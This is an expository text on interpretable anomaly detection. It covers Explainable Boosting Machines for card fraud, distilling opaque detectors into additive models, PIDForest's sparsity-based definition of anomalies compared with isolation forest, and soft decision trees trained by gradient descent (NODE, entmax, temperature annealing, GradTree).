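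*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) measured the blind spot on artificial data with 50 to 200 strongly correlated features. Each anomaly broke the correlation among a few features, while each feature's value stayed close to normal. ECOD's AUC was 53%, barely better than guessing. Diop's detector, WAND, which looks for extreme values along random mixtures of the features, had an AUC of 91%. On 47 real datasets the gap was only about three points, which suggests that many anomalies in common benchmarks have at least one unusual value that counting can find.

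### How an Explainable Boosting Machine learns from labels

A bank wants to find fraudulent payments, but counting finds rare ones, many of which are harmless. If the bank has labelled examples, it can fit a GAM or GA²M to them in the usual way, with y = 1 for fraud. The sum of the curves is the log-odds of fraud, which serves as an anomaly score.

The EBM from the previous section fits this model by boosting. The algorithm goes through the features in turn and trains a small tree on one feature at a time (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025, *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*). It starts with flat curves and a constant that reproduces the overall fraud rate. Suppose that rate is 1%, so the model initially predicts 1% for every payment. The residual, which is the label minus the prediction, is 0.99 for a fraud and −0.01 for an honest payment. If 10% of payments take place at night and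 4% of those are fraudulent, the average residual is +0.03 at night and about −0.003 by day. A tree trained on the hour separates night from day, and the algorithm adds a small fraction of the tree's output, such as 5%, to the hour's curve. It then updates the residuals and moves on to the next feature, often cycling through all the features hundreds or thousands of times.

Each tree splits on a single feature, so it is a step function of that feature. The sum of all the trees for the hour is therefore also a step function of the hour. After training, the algorithm can discard the trees and keep one lookup table per feature. It also trains several models on different samples of the data and averages their curves to reduce noise.

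Because the steps are small, the order of the features matters little. Suppose a table contains the same column twice. If each tree corrected the whole error, the first copy would get a steep curve and the second a flat one. With steps of 5%, the first copy removes 5% of the error, the second removes 5% of the remaining 95%, and so on. In a squared-error fit, the first copy ends up with about 51% of the effect and the second with 49%. This split is fairer, but a reader who sees only one of the two curves will underestimate the effect by about half.

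The EBM adds pairwise terms after the main effects. Lou and colleagues developed FAST to rank the candidate pairs without fitting a full heatmap for each. FAST takes the residuals left by the main effects and tests each pair with a crude model, which cuts each feature's range once to divide the records into four quadrants and predicts the average residual in each. It tries the possible positions of the two cuts and records the largest reduction in squared error. In the pump example, if the two mismatched records are labelled as faults, the main effects can't separate them from the rest, but the four quadrants match the four combinations exactly, so the pair would rank high. The EBM then boosts small two-feature trees on only the best-ranked pairs.

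A standard plot of these curves gives little indication of how uncertain they are. This is a particular problem with rare anomalies, because a tall step at the edge of a curve may rest on three or four frauds. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on many resampled copies of the data, which is slow. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) changes the algorithm so that it averages its trees instead of summing them. This makes the limit of the procedure simple enough to calculate a confidence band around each curve, in time that depends on the number of bins, not the number of records. The theory assumes that the true curves have no jumps, so it doesn't cover artifacts like the drop at a PFratio of 332.

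### An EBM on card fraud

Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli (2026), in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine*, used a public dataset of 284,807 European card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. They did not balance the classes by duplicating frauds or discarding legitimate payments. They tested 25 sequences of data scaling and nine of 81 candidate combinations of settings, and chose an EBM with 20 pairwise terms. They then kept the 18 features that the EBM ranked highest, trained four other kinds of model on the same features, and compared them all by cross-validation, which uses every payment as test data once.

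In this table, precision is the share of flagged payments that were fraudulent, and recall is the share of frauds that the model flagged. XGBoost is a widely used program for boosting trees, each of which can split on several features.

| Model | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 98.3% | 91.7% | 76.3% |
| Logistic regression | 97.9% | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| XGBoost | 97.7% | 80.6% | 82.2% |
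| Random forest | 97.6% | 94.2% | 76.1% |
| Single decision tree | 92.4% | 69.9% | 81.0% |

The EBM has the highest AUC, but XGBoost finds more of the fraud. Over the whole dataset, these rates amount to about 375 frauds caught and 34 false alarms for the EBM, against 404 caught and 97 false alarms for XGBoost. Much of this difference may come from the thresholds. When tuning XGBoost, Fazel and colleagues gave each fraud ten times the weight of an honest payment, which raises the model's scores and makes it flag more payments.

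The lead of 0.6 points in AUC is also weak evidence that the EBM is the better model. The researchers used the EBM to select the features for all its competitors, and they tuned the models on the same data that they used to compare them. The tuning seems to have made little difference, since Liyanage and Thayasivam trained an EBM with default settings on this dataset and also got an AUC of 98.3%, with a standard deviation of about half a point. Logistic regression, a GAM whose curves are all straight lines, came within half a point of the best result, so the dataset is a poor test of whether curves and heatmaps are worth having.

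The dataset is an even poorer test of interpretability. To protect the cardholders, its publishers replaced 28 of the 30 features with principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the original columns, and did not disclose what those columns were. Fazel and colleagues show the breakdown of one fraud to which the EBM gave a probability of 92.7%. The breakdown is exact, but an investigator could do nothing with it, because the largest contribution comes from a feature called V14, with a value of −3.46, and nobody outside the publishers can tell what V14 measures.

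### Training an additive model on an opaque detector's verdicts

Many organisations have no labels but do have an opaque detector that works reasonably well. They can run that detector (the teacher) over their data and train an additive model (the student) to reproduce its outputs, which are known as pseudo-labels. Engineers have tried this on a year of hourly electricity readings from 200 buildings. An ensemble of XGBoost and LightGBM, another program for boosting trees, labelled the unlabelled readings as normal or anomalous, and an EBM was trained on those labels. Both programs need labels themselves, so in a pipeline like this any bias in the original labels passes through two models before it reaches the plots.

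*Deployment-Oriented Interpretable Fraud Detection via Hybrid Explainable Boosting Machines with Concept–Raw Fusion* (2026) gives a more detailed picture of what a teacher contributes. The data is IEEE-CIS, a public set of 590,540 payments with fraud labels, and the researchers trained on the earliest 70% and tested on the latest 15%. XGBoost was the teacher. The student was an EBM with one curve per feature, and its target was a mixture of the true label y and the teacher's probability p:

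target = 0.65y + 0.35p

If the teacher gave an honest payment a probability of 0.9, the payment's target would be 0.315 instead of 0. The student's inputs were the eight raw columns the teacher relied on most and 63 features the researchers designed to be readable, such as how often a device had appeared before and whether an email address was new for that customer.

The researchers compared the models by the area under the precision-recall curve. The student reached 0.407, against 0.478 for its teacher and 0.489 for CatBoost, a third program for boosting trees. In this case at least, much of the accuracy depended on columns that outsiders could not interpret. An EBM with only the eight raw columns reached 0.372, and one with only the readable features reached 0.189. The two most important inputs of the final student were the raw columns C1 and C14, whose meaning the publishers of the data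 have not revealed.

The researchers also varied the teacher's weight in the target from 0 to 0.75, and the result stayed between 0.406 and 0.407. With a weight of 0 the student learns from the true labels alone, so the teacher's probabilities added almost nothing, although the teacher had still chosen the eight raw columns. This is probably because the student fell short for lack of pairwise terms, which a better target can't make up for. The student's clear advantage was speed, as explaining one payment took 4 milliseconds, compared with 439 for XGBoost with SHAP.

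When there are no true labels to mix in, the student can only be as good as the teacher's labels. Suppose 100 of 10,000 meter readings are real anomalies, and the teacher flags 100 readings, of which 60 are real. A student that reproduces these pseudo-labels perfectly has a precision of 100% against them but only 60% against the truth. Detecting the difference requires labels from another source, such as an engineer's inspection. Training may remove some isolated errors, because a smooth curve can't follow them, but systematic errors remain. If the teacher flags every public holiday because the buildings are empty, the student will learn a clear effect for holidays. An analyst who sees that effect may recognise the mistake, which would be much harder to spot in the teacher.

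The student's plots describe the student exactly, but they may be wrong about the teacher. Suppose a teacher flags the pump records where the two answers differ, and a student with only main effects is trained on the teacher's labels. Both of the student's curves will be flat, which suggests that neither feature matters, although the teacher uses nothing else. The student's poor agreement with the teacher would reveal the problem here, but even perfect agreement doesn't prove that the two models work alike. If the pump and the valve always matched in the training data, a teacher that used only the pump and a student that used both equally could give the same output on every record. They would differ on the first record with a mismatch, which is when an explanation would matter most. If the student replaces the teacher, its plots are as exact as those of any other GAM, but if the teacher still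 makes the decisions, the student is a post-hoc explanation.

A safer way to use an opaque model is to have it choose only the terms, then fit their shapes to the true labels. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, fitted TabPFN, a pretrained transformer for tables, to each of 79 small datasets. They queried it to find which features it combined, and passed the most frequent combinations to an EBM. Among nine ways of choosing the terms, theirs had an average rank of 3.1 for classification, compared with 3.8 for FAST. An error by TabPFN can add a useless plot or omit a useful one, but it can't put a false label into the training data. Unlike FAST, their method can also propose combinations of three features, although these don't fit on a single heatmap.

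## Sparse regions as the definition of an anomaly

Counting pairs of values catches the two faulty pump records from the previous section, but with numerical features it leaves most cells nearly empty. A detector therefore needs a rule for how large a region to count records in. Gopalan, Sharan and Wieder (2019) derive such a rule in *PIDForest* from their definition of an anomaly as a record that a few feature values single out, or nearly single out. They call this partial identification (PID), and DIAD uses the same definition.

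### The white elephant and the white rabbit

Anomalies can be identified with shorter descriptions than normal records. Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with a table that has a row for every animal on the planet. Alice wants to tell Bob which animal she has in mind, using as little information as possible. If it is a white elephant, the species and colour leave about fifty candidates, and the weight or age will probably identify it. If it is a white rabbit, tens of millions of candidates remain after she gives the species and colour. She could give the rabbit's weight to many decimal places, but each digit adds to the information she has to send.

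With yes-or-no features, one can measure the length of a description in bits. Each feature that Alice reveals costs one bit. The records that match x on all the revealed features, including x itself, are its impostors, and picking one record from a list of N impostors costs log₂ N bits. The description length of x is the cheapest total over all sets S of features:

pidLength(x) = min over S of ( |S| + log₂ |Imp(x, S)| )

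In the pump table, 998 of the 1,000 records have matching answers and two have mismatched ones. Revealing both answers of a mismatched record takes 2 bits and identifies it uniquely, so its description length is 2 bits. For a matching record, the same two answers leave 499 candidates, for a total of about 11 bits. Revealing nothing and picking the record from the full list takes only log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The two mismatched records, which HBOS and ECOD missed, therefore have much shorter descriptions than the rest.

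Alice only has to identify a record partially, because identifying it completely can require revealing many features even when the record is unremarkable. Suppose 30 records each have a single "yes" among 30 features, each in a different feature, and one more record has none. To separate that last record from the rest, Alice would have to reveal all 30 features, whereas specifying its position in the list of 31 records takes only 5 bits.

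In *Population Recovery and Partial Identification*, Wigderson and Yehudayoff used the idea to reconstruct an unknown set of vectors from samples with most of the information erased or scrambled. Gopalan and colleagues later applied it to anomalies and extended it to numerical features.

### From descriptions to boxes

For a numerical feature, Alice gives an interval instead of an answer. An interval that covers a share p of the feature's range costs log₂(1/p) bits, so half the range costs 1 bit, like a yes-or-no answer, and an eighth costs 3. Intervals on several features together mark out a box, whose volume is the product of the shares. The total cost is then log₂(1/volume) plus log₂ of the number of records in the box, and it is lowest for the box with the most volume per record. Gopalan and colleagues use that ratio as the anomaly score:

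PIDScore(x) = max over boxes C containing x of vol(C) / (number of data points in C)

Chang and colleagues divide by the share of the data instead of the number of records. This gives the sparsity of a box,

s = V / D

where V is the box's share of the volume of feature space and D is its share of the data. The change multiplies every score by the same constant, so the ranking stays the same, and the number becomes easier to read. A box with a sparsity of 250 holds 250 times fewer records than it would if the data filled the space evenly. The combination "running with the valve closed" takes up a quarter of the pump's feature space and holds a thousandth of the data, so its sparsity is 0.25/0.001 = 250. Since the box that spans the whole space has a sparsity of 1, no record can score below 1.

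### Why a tree should maximise the variance

There are far too many boxes to try them all. A decision tree is a practical substitute because its leaves divide the space into boxes that don't overlap. A useful tree would put the anomalies in a few very sparse leaves and the normal records in crowded ones.

Average sparsity can't measure this. Suppose one picks a record at random and notes the sparsity of its leaf. A leaf comes up with probability D, so the average is

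Σ D · s = Σ D · (V/D) = Σ V = 1

for every possible tree, because the volumes of the leaves add up to the whole space. If a split makes one part of the space sparser, another part must become denser. The variance does depend on the split, however. It is the average of s² minus the square of the mean:

Var(s) = Σ D · s² − 1 = Σ V²/D − 1

Maximising the variance is therefore the same as maximising the sum of V²/D over the leaves.

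Chang and colleagues illustrate sparsity with the blood pressure of intensive-care patients, on a scale from 0 to 400. Suppose 0.1% of the patients are above 300 and half are above 120. The table compares a split at 300 with a split at 120.

| Split | Part | V | D | Sparsity | V²/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at 300 | below | 0.75 | 0.999 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| at 300 | above | 0.25 | 0.001 | 250 | 62.5 |
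| at 120 | below | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| at 120 | above | 0.70 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.98 |

The variance is 63.06 − 1 ≈ 62 for the split at 300 and 1.16 − 1 = 0.16 for the split at 120. A tree that maximises the variance will cut off the few extreme patients and keep the bulk of the data together, whereas a tree grown to divide the patients evenly would split the bulk.

The measure also discourages splits on irrelevant features. Chang and colleagues prove that if a feature is uniform noise, the sparsity on both sides of any cut approaches 1 as the number of records grows, so the variance approaches zero. Some variance remains in small samples. If one of 100 records lies alone in the outermost 5% of a noise feature's range, that cut has a variance of 0.16, as much as the split at 120. With 50 noise features, at least one gap of this size is more likely than not. The split at 300 still has a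 much higher variance.

### How PIDForest works

PIDForest builds its trees as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the records (100 in most of the tests) and start with one box that spans the full range of every feature.
2. For each feature, find the cuts that divide the box into a few intervals, usually no more than five, with the greatest variance of sparsity.
3. Split the box along the feature with the greatest variance.
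4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in each new box until it holds at most one record or the tree reaches its maximum depth, which was 10 in the tests.
5. Label each leaf with its sparsity.

A new record falls into one leaf of each tree. By the definition of PIDScore, its score should be the largest sparsity among those leaves, but a single odd tree could then determine the score. Gopalan and colleagues instead take the 75th percentile over typically 50 trees, so a sparse box that fewer than a quarter of the trees find does not affect the score.

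A sample of 100 patients will usually include nobody with a blood pressure above 300, but the tree can still score such a reading because it covers the whole range up to 400. If the two highest readings in the sample are 180 and 190, a cut halfway between them creates a leaf that covers more than half the range but contains only one record, so its sparsity is about 54. A patient with a reading of 310 falls into that leaf and scores high, but so does a patient with a reading of 190, which is one reason to use many trees.

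Step 2 takes up most of the computing time. Gopalan and colleagues show that it is equivalent to a well-studied problem, approximating a list of numbers by a few flat steps with the least squared error. On a list of 300 numbers, a fast approximate method found five steps in 0.05 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the exact method. In a test on a time series, three to six intervals worked about equally well, and better than two. With three intervals, one split can cut off both tails of a distribution, or a gap in its middle.

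The leaf that a record falls into also serves as an explanation, since it lists features and ranges that are rare in combination. But Chang and colleagues classify PIDForest as not interpretable. A leaf ten levels down can involve ten features, which is too many to plot. DIAD keeps PIDForest's objective but limits each tree to two features and optimises the splits by gradient descent.

### Isolation forest compared

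The random cuts of isolation forest also divide the space into boxes, and its path-length score is related to sparsity. After k random cuts a box has an expected volume of 2⁻ᵏ, so a record that is alone after a few cuts lies in a large, nearly empty box. But a record in a sparse box has a short path only if the random cuts often produce such a box. Elephants are common and so are white animals, so isolating a white elephant takes a cut on species and another on colour. The first two random cuts fall on those two features 2% of the time in a table with 10 features, and 0.06% of the time in a table with 60.

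Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, found a second weakness by working out the average path length exactly for data with one feature. The path length of a value is a sum over all the gaps between neighbouring values, in which each gap contributes its length divided by the distance from the value to the gap's far end. Take the nine values

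0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, 10, 11, 12

The 6 is the obvious anomaly, three units from its nearest neighbours when every other value has a neighbour one unit away. By this formula it takes 3.23 cuts on average to isolate the 6, but only 2.94 to isolate the 0 or the 12. Isolation forest therefore ranks the two ends as more anomalous, because a single cut can isolate a value at the end of the range, while isolating one in the middle always takes a cut on each side. PIDScore ranks the 6 first, with a sparsity of 4.5, because it is alone between 3 and 9, in half the range with a ninth of the data. The 3 and the 9 come next with scores of 3, and the two ends score 1.35.

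Isolation forest finds a central anomaly if the gap is wide enough, but Zheng and colleagues show that the required width grows with the square root of the number of normal records. Their formula covers only one feature, and they show that it fails for as few as four points in two dimensions.

### How PIDForest performed

Gopalan and colleagues compared PIDForest with six other detectors on 12 datasets, eight derived from classification tasks and four from time series. By their count, PIDForest was best or joint best on six datasets, while isolation forest, nearest neighbours and principal component analysis (PCA) were each best or joint best on three. PIDForest's six include Seismic, where nearest neighbours scored slightly higher (74.0% against 73.3%). PIDForest's mean AUC was 85.1%, slightly above isolation forest's 84.1%.

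PIDForest did badly on some datasets. On Vowels, a set of speech recordings, its AUC was 74.1%, compared with 97.5% for the nearest-neighbour detector. A reviewer asked about such cases in the paper's published reviews (NeurIPS, 2019). Gopalan and colleagues suggest that individual columns may not be the right units for describing audio and images. The nearest-neighbour detector's distance combines all the columns, while PIDForest's boxes constrain them one at a time. The same weakness should affect any detector built from splits on single features.

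The advantage is clearer when many features are irrelevant. Gopalan and colleagues added 50 columns of uniform noise to two datasets with six features each. The table gives the AUC for four of the detectors before and after the noise was added. The one-class SVM is an older method that draws a boundary around most of the data.

| Dataset | PIDForest | Isolation forest | Nearest neighbours | One-class SVM |
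|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | 87.6% | 81.9% | 75.1% | 54.7% |
| Thyroid with noise | 75.1% | 64.1% | 49.5% | 49.4% |
| Mammography | 84.0% | 86.2% | 83.9% | 87.2% |
| Mammography with noise | 82.9% | 72.2% | 81.7% | 87.2% |

On Mammography, isolation forest starts ahead of PIDForest but ends more than ten points behind. The SVM is unaffected by the noise and beats both, so PIDForest is not the only method that resists noise. When Chang and colleagues later repeated the experiment, all their figures for PIDForest and isolation forest were within a point of these.

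Tests on artificial data gave similar results. Gopalan and colleagues drew 1,000 points from two overlapping two-dimensional clusters, treated the 100 least likely points as the anomalies, and added as many as 19 noise features. With six or more of these, isolation forest did no better than chance. PIDForest was more accurate even without noise, mainly because isolation forest treated the points between the two clusters as normal, as the nine-value example would suggest. Some other detectors performed well until the researchers made the noise range five times wider, as a change of units might. This lowered the accuracy of every detector except PIDForest.

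The masking test uses anomalies that are repeated many times. The dataset had 970 points with ten features, each set at random to −1 or 1, and 30 identical points with a zero in every feature. PIDForest consistently reported the 30 copies as anomalies, because a three-way split on any one feature puts them all in a middle interval with half the range and 3% of the data, which gives a sparsity of about 17. Isolation forest found them only when each tree used a small sample, which contains few of the copies. Zheng and colleagues' theory predicts a similar difficulty for groups of anomalies at the edge of the data, where the gap that isolation forest requires grows with the square of the group's size.

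PIDForest differs from isolation forest in both its splits and its score, so Gopalan and colleagues also tested PIDForest's trees with depth as the score. The AUC fell from 87.6% to 84.7% on Thyroid and from 84.0% to 78.3% on Mammography. The trees still beat isolation forest on Thyroid, so the choice of splits must account for part of the gain there. They did worse than isolation forest on Mammography, plausibly because splits chosen for high variance may cut off a dense region early, which makes a leaf's depth a poor measure of how empty it is.

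### A search without a guarantee

PIDForest is a heuristic. Gopalan and colleagues write that they know of no way to compute PIDScore exactly, or even to approximate it with a provable guarantee, that scales well with both the number of records and the number of features. The trees choose one split at a time, and a sparse box may not be detectable until several splits have been made.

In the pump data, for example, a split on either answer alone puts half the records on each side, so both parts have a sparsity of 1 and the variance is zero. With only two features this does no harm, because the next split isolates the fault. If the table also had 50 noise features, the first split would use whichever noise feature had the largest accidental gap.

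Gopalan, Levin and Wieder (2019), in *Finding Skewed Subcubes Under a Distribution*, prove that finding unusually sparse or crowded boxes can be as hard as a problem called sparse noisy parity, whatever algorithm is used. For example, a table might record a lamp and hundreds of switches, where the lamp is nearly always on when an odd number of k particular switches are on, and nearly always off otherwise. If the other switches are unrelated, every box that leaves out the lamp or one of those k switches holds exactly the share of the data that its volume would suggest. Only boxes that fix all of them are unusually sparse or crowded. With n switches, the best algorithm known in 2019 for sparse noisy parity needed time of about n^(0.8k). Such data may be rare in practice, and the result doesn't rule out good performance on ordinary tables. A detector limited to pairs of features, like DIAD,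 cannot find boxes that depend on more than two features.

### What the volume depends on

Gopalan and colleagues call their definition scale-invariant. This is true for a change of units, but other changes do affect the score. Converting blood pressure from one unit to another, for example, multiplies every interval and the whole range by the same factor, so each interval's share of the range stays the same.

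A change in a feature's recorded minimum or maximum changes the sparsity of its regions. Suppose 0.1% of patients have a blood pressure below 60 and another 0.1% are above 300. On a range of 0 to 400, the region below 60 has a sparsity of 0.15/0.001 = 150 (its share of the range divided by its share of patients), and the region above 300 has a sparsity of 250. If someone types 4,000 instead of 400 for one patient, the region below 60 shrinks to 1.5% of the range and its sparsity falls to 15, so dangerously low blood pressure looks ten times less unusual. The sparsity of the region above 300 rises to about 925. The NeurIPS reviewer also asked whether the algorithm works for features with no natural bounds. It can, but the most extreme record then determines the range.

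A non-linear change of scale can alter the score even more. Suppose payments range from €1 to €100,000 and 1% of them are under €10. On the ordinary scale, these payments occupy about 0.009% of the range and have a sparsity of 0.009, which is extremely normal. On a logarithmic scale, they occupy a fifth of the range and have a sparsity of 20. Both scales are commonly used for amounts of money.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this problem affects all density-based scores, even with a perfect density estimate. A reversible change of scale can make any continuous distribution uniform, so that every point has the same density. For a single feature, replacing each value by its rank does this. Each interval's share of the data then equals its share of the range, so all sparsities equal 1. In a table with several features, ranking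 each one separately removes the evidence from single features but leaves rare combinations visible. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a detector needs explicit assumptions about what counts as unusual. In PIDForest and DIAD, the choice of scale is one such assumption, even if the analyst doesn't make it deliberately.

Categories need a similar decision. Gopalan and colleagues suggest giving each value an equal share of the range, so each answer to a yes-or-no question has length 1/2 and each of 200 countries has length 1/200. A "yes" that occurs in 1% of the records then has a sparsity of 50, while a country must occur in only 0.01% of them to have the same sparsity. Grouping the countries into continents would change the sparsity.

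Even with a sensible scale, the records in a sparse region are unusual but not necessarily harmful or important. Chang and colleagues give an example from Donors, a dataset of school funding proposals in which the labelled anomalies are the outstanding proposals. Proposals that are not fully funded are rarer, so they count as more anomalous under the sparsity definition, even though full funding is a well-known sign of an outstanding proposal. PIDForest can't correct this even if an analyst has labels, because no step of the algorithm uses them.

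## How decision trees are made trainable by back-propagation

Gradient descent could use labels to correct a tree, because it adjusts the splits a little at a time. It also adjusts all the splits together, whereas PIDForest and conventional tree algorithms fix one split before they look for the next. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) shows the difference on a toy table of 20 Titanic passengers with two features, age and fare. CART, the standard algorithm, splits on age first because that split looks better by itself, and its tree classifies 85% of the passengers correctly. A tree trained by gradient descent splits on fare first and classifies all 20 correctly.

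The two obstacles to training decision trees by back-propagation are the discrete choice of feature and the hard step at the threshold. Popov, Morozov and Babenko (2019), in *Neural Oblivious Decision Ensembles for Deep Learning on Tabular Data*, replaced both with soft versions. Their network, NODE, consists of trees with an unusually simple shape.

### A tree as a lookup table

An oblivious decision tree applies the same test at every node of a given depth. An ordinary tree of depth six can have 63 different tests, but an oblivious one has only six. Their results select one of 2⁶ = 64 leaves, so the tree is a lookup table. Each oblivious tree is weaker than an ordinary one, but Popov and colleagues point out that ensembles of them are less prone to overfitting and that a computer can run all the tests at once. The boosting program CatBoost uses oblivious trees for the same reasons.

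Let cᵢ be the answer to question i, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let R be the list of leaf values. For a tree of depth C, the output is

h(x) = R · ( [c₁, 1 − c₁] ⊗ [c₂, 1 − c₂] ⊗ … ⊗ [c_C, 1 − c_C] )

The outer product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the next, which gives one weight per leaf. The dot product then multiplies each leaf's value by its weight and adds up the results. If all the answers are 0 or 1, one leaf has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, so the output is that leaf's value. The formula still works for answers in between, and the output is a weighted average of the leaf values.

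For example, a tree might test whether a payment is over €100 and whether it was made after 10 p.m. The soft answers for one payment might be 0.8 and 0.3.

| Over €100 | After 10 p.m. | Leaf weight |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
| yes | no | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| no | yes | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| no | no | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |

If the last leaf has the value 1 and the others 0, the output is (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) = 0.14. Its derivative with respect to the first answer is −(1 − c₂) = −0.7, so a slightly less confident "yes" to the first question would raise the output. The derivative with respect to each leaf value is that leaf's weight, so this one payment can adjust all four values.

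### Entmax and entmoid

NODE doesn't choose one feature for a question. It gives each feature j an adjustable score Fⱼ, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and asks about the weighted sum:

f(x) = Σⱼ xⱼ · entmax(F)ⱼ

The usual function for turning scores into weights is softmax, which makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its score. An exponential is never zero, so every feature keeps some influence on every question. Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, introduced entmax for translation and similar language tasks, where softmax gives some probability to every word in the vocabulary. Their function is

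entmax(F)ⱼ = max( (α − 1)Fⱼ − θ, 0 )^(1/(α − 1))

where θ is the one threshold that makes the weights add up to 1. Any feature whose scaled score is below θ gets a weight of exactly zero. The setting α controls the sparsity. As α approaches 1 the function becomes softmax, and at α = 2 it is an older function called sparsemax. NODE uses α = 1.5, which squares the part of Fⱼ/2 that lies above θ. The function is still in use: *EntmaxKV* (2026) applies it to attention in language models, where it lets the model ignore most of the earlier text completely.

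Here are the weights for three features with scores of 2, 1 and −1:

| Feature | Score | Softmax | Entmax (α = 1.5) | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 2 | 70.5% | 83.1% | 100% |
| Hour | 1 | 25.9% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Country | −1 | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |

For the comparison with the threshold b, NODE applies entmax to just two scores, t and 0, and takes the weight of the first. Here t = (f(x) − b)/w, and w is an adjustable width. Chang and colleagues call this function entmoid. With α = 1.5, the formula above works out to

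entmoid(t) = (t + √(8 − t²))² / 16 for t between −2 and 2

with 0 below that range and 1 above it. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), is the usual soft step, but it never quite reaches 0 or 1. At t = 2 it still gives only 0.88. If a record is that far from the threshold on all six questions of a tree, the sigmoid puts just 47% of its weight in the correct leaf, while entmoid puts all of it there.

The payment in the example could be one of €145. With a threshold of €100 and a width of €50, t is 0.9 and entmoid gives the soft answer of 0.8. Its slope at that point is 0.30, so by the chain rule the derivative of the output with respect to the threshold is

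−0.7 × 0.30 × (−1/50) = +0.0042 per euro

If the payment's label is 1, gradient descent therefore raises the threshold. An increase of €10 would raise the output from 0.14 to 0.18.

Popov and colleagues tested four ways of making the choices. When predicting a song's release year from 90 audio features, a one-layer network had a mean squared error of 77.4 with entmax, 78.1 with sparsemax and 78.4 with softmax. With two layers, sparsemax did better than entmax on the songs (76.8 against 77.1), and on the other dataset, Epsilon, softmax and entmax had the same error rate with eight layers. These results contradict the paper's statement that entmax outperformed the others in all the experiments. Sparsity improves accuracy only slightly. The exact zeros matter more for interpretability, since a feature with a weight of zero has no effect on the question.

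### Temperature annealing

Entmax can still spread its weight over several features, which makes a tree harder to read. In *NODE-GAM*, Chang and colleagues use temperature annealing to push the weight towards a single feature. They divide the scores by a temperature T before applying entmax, and lower T steadily from 1 to 0 over the first part of training. At T = 0.5, the scores of 2, 1 and −1 become 4, 2 and −2, and entmax gives the amount all the weight. With α = 1.5, this happens whenever the highest score after division exceeds the next by at least 2. Softmax would give the amount 88% at that temperature, and would approach 100% only as T approached 0.

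Training also cannot change the choice of feature once that choice is hard. Peters and colleagues' formula for the slopes of entmax gives zero for every score once one feature has all the weight. If the amount was ahead when the temperature fell, gradient descent can no longer switch to the hour, even if the hour would have been the better feature. It can still improve the thresholds and leaf values as long as the splits themselves are soft.

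The splits can go through the same process, with t/T in place of t. Chang and colleagues do this in DIAD, whose search for sparse regions works badly with smooth splits. For the threshold of €100 and the width of €50, annealing has this effect:

| Temperature | Amounts with a soft answer | Answer for €145 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0 to €200 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | €50 to €150 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | €90 to €110 | 1 |

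Back-propagation can move the threshold only through payments that the split sends partly to both sides. At a temperature of 1, these include every payment up to €200, but the tree has no clear boundary at €100, so even the €145 payment is split between the two sides. At 0.1, the boundary is nearly sharp, but only payments within €10 of it affect the threshold, and the slope at the threshold is ten times as steep. The threshold's movements are then noisier because they depend on a few records, each with a large effect. At zero, the split is a hard test for "over €100", and back-propagation cannot move the threshold.

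NODE has no such schedule that forces splits to sharpen. Its width w is adjusted during training, so a split can become sharper if that lowers the loss. Popov and colleagues set the initial widths so that every record in the first batch gets soft answers, which lets every split learn from the start.

### Other ways to train trees by gradient descent

A straight-through estimator uses hard splits to compute the output and soft ones to compute the gradient. For the €145 payment, the hard answers are "yes" and "no", so the output is 0. The backward pass treats the first answer as soft, and the resulting gradient indicates that a higher threshold would raise the output. Training therefore raises the threshold gradually, but the output stays at 0 until the threshold passes €145, and then jumps to 1. The output and the gradient come from different functions, but the tree is hard throughout training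 and needs no schedule.

Marton built a method called GradTree on this idea. It uses entmax for the features and then rounds the largest weight up to 1. It also stores a separate threshold for every feature at every node, because a threshold of €100 is useless if the node switches to the hour. Hard routing means that each record affects only a small part of the tree, so the choice of optimiser matters a great deal. In an ensemble version called GRANDE, plain gradient descent reached an average F1 score of 46% on 19 datasets, while Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter and smooths successive steps, reached 79%. (The F1 score combines precision and recall, and Marton averages it over the classes.)

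Another approach, Gumbel-softmax, adds random noise to the scores and so picks a single feature at random, with better-scoring features more likely. It did badly in both studies. On Epsilon, Popov and colleagues measured an error rate of 20% with one layer and 31% with eight, against about 10% for entmax. They suspect that the noise in the early layers makes their outputs useless to the later ones. Marton compared three methods on single trees, using 22 datasets with two classes and 14 with more. These are the average F1 scores with tuned settings:

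| Method | Two classes | More than two |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-through with entmax | 77.1% | 69.9% |
| Temperature annealing | 75.9% | 60.1% |
| Straight-through with Gumbel-softmax | 56.9% | 29.7% |

Annealing performs almost as well as GradTree's own method when there are two classes, but clearly worse when there are more. The two-class result is the relevant one for separating anomalies from normal records, although these trees were all trained on labelled data.

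Marton also criticises entmoid because its slope is exactly zero for records far from the threshold. The softsign function, whose slope shrinks slowly and never reaches zero, did better in GRANDE. But the sigmoid did worse than entmoid even though its slope never reaches zero either, so entmoid's zero slope can't be the only reason softsign did better.

Some methods avoid choosing which feature to split on. Marton describes Deep Neural Decision Trees, which split every feature and combine the results, so the number of leaves doubles with each feature, reaching 4,096 for 12 features and over a billion for 30. Another method keeps a hard forest and averages its output over many slightly noisy copies of a record, which smooths the jumps in the output enough to give a gradient. Its developers used it to adjust the thresholds but kept the choice of features fixed.

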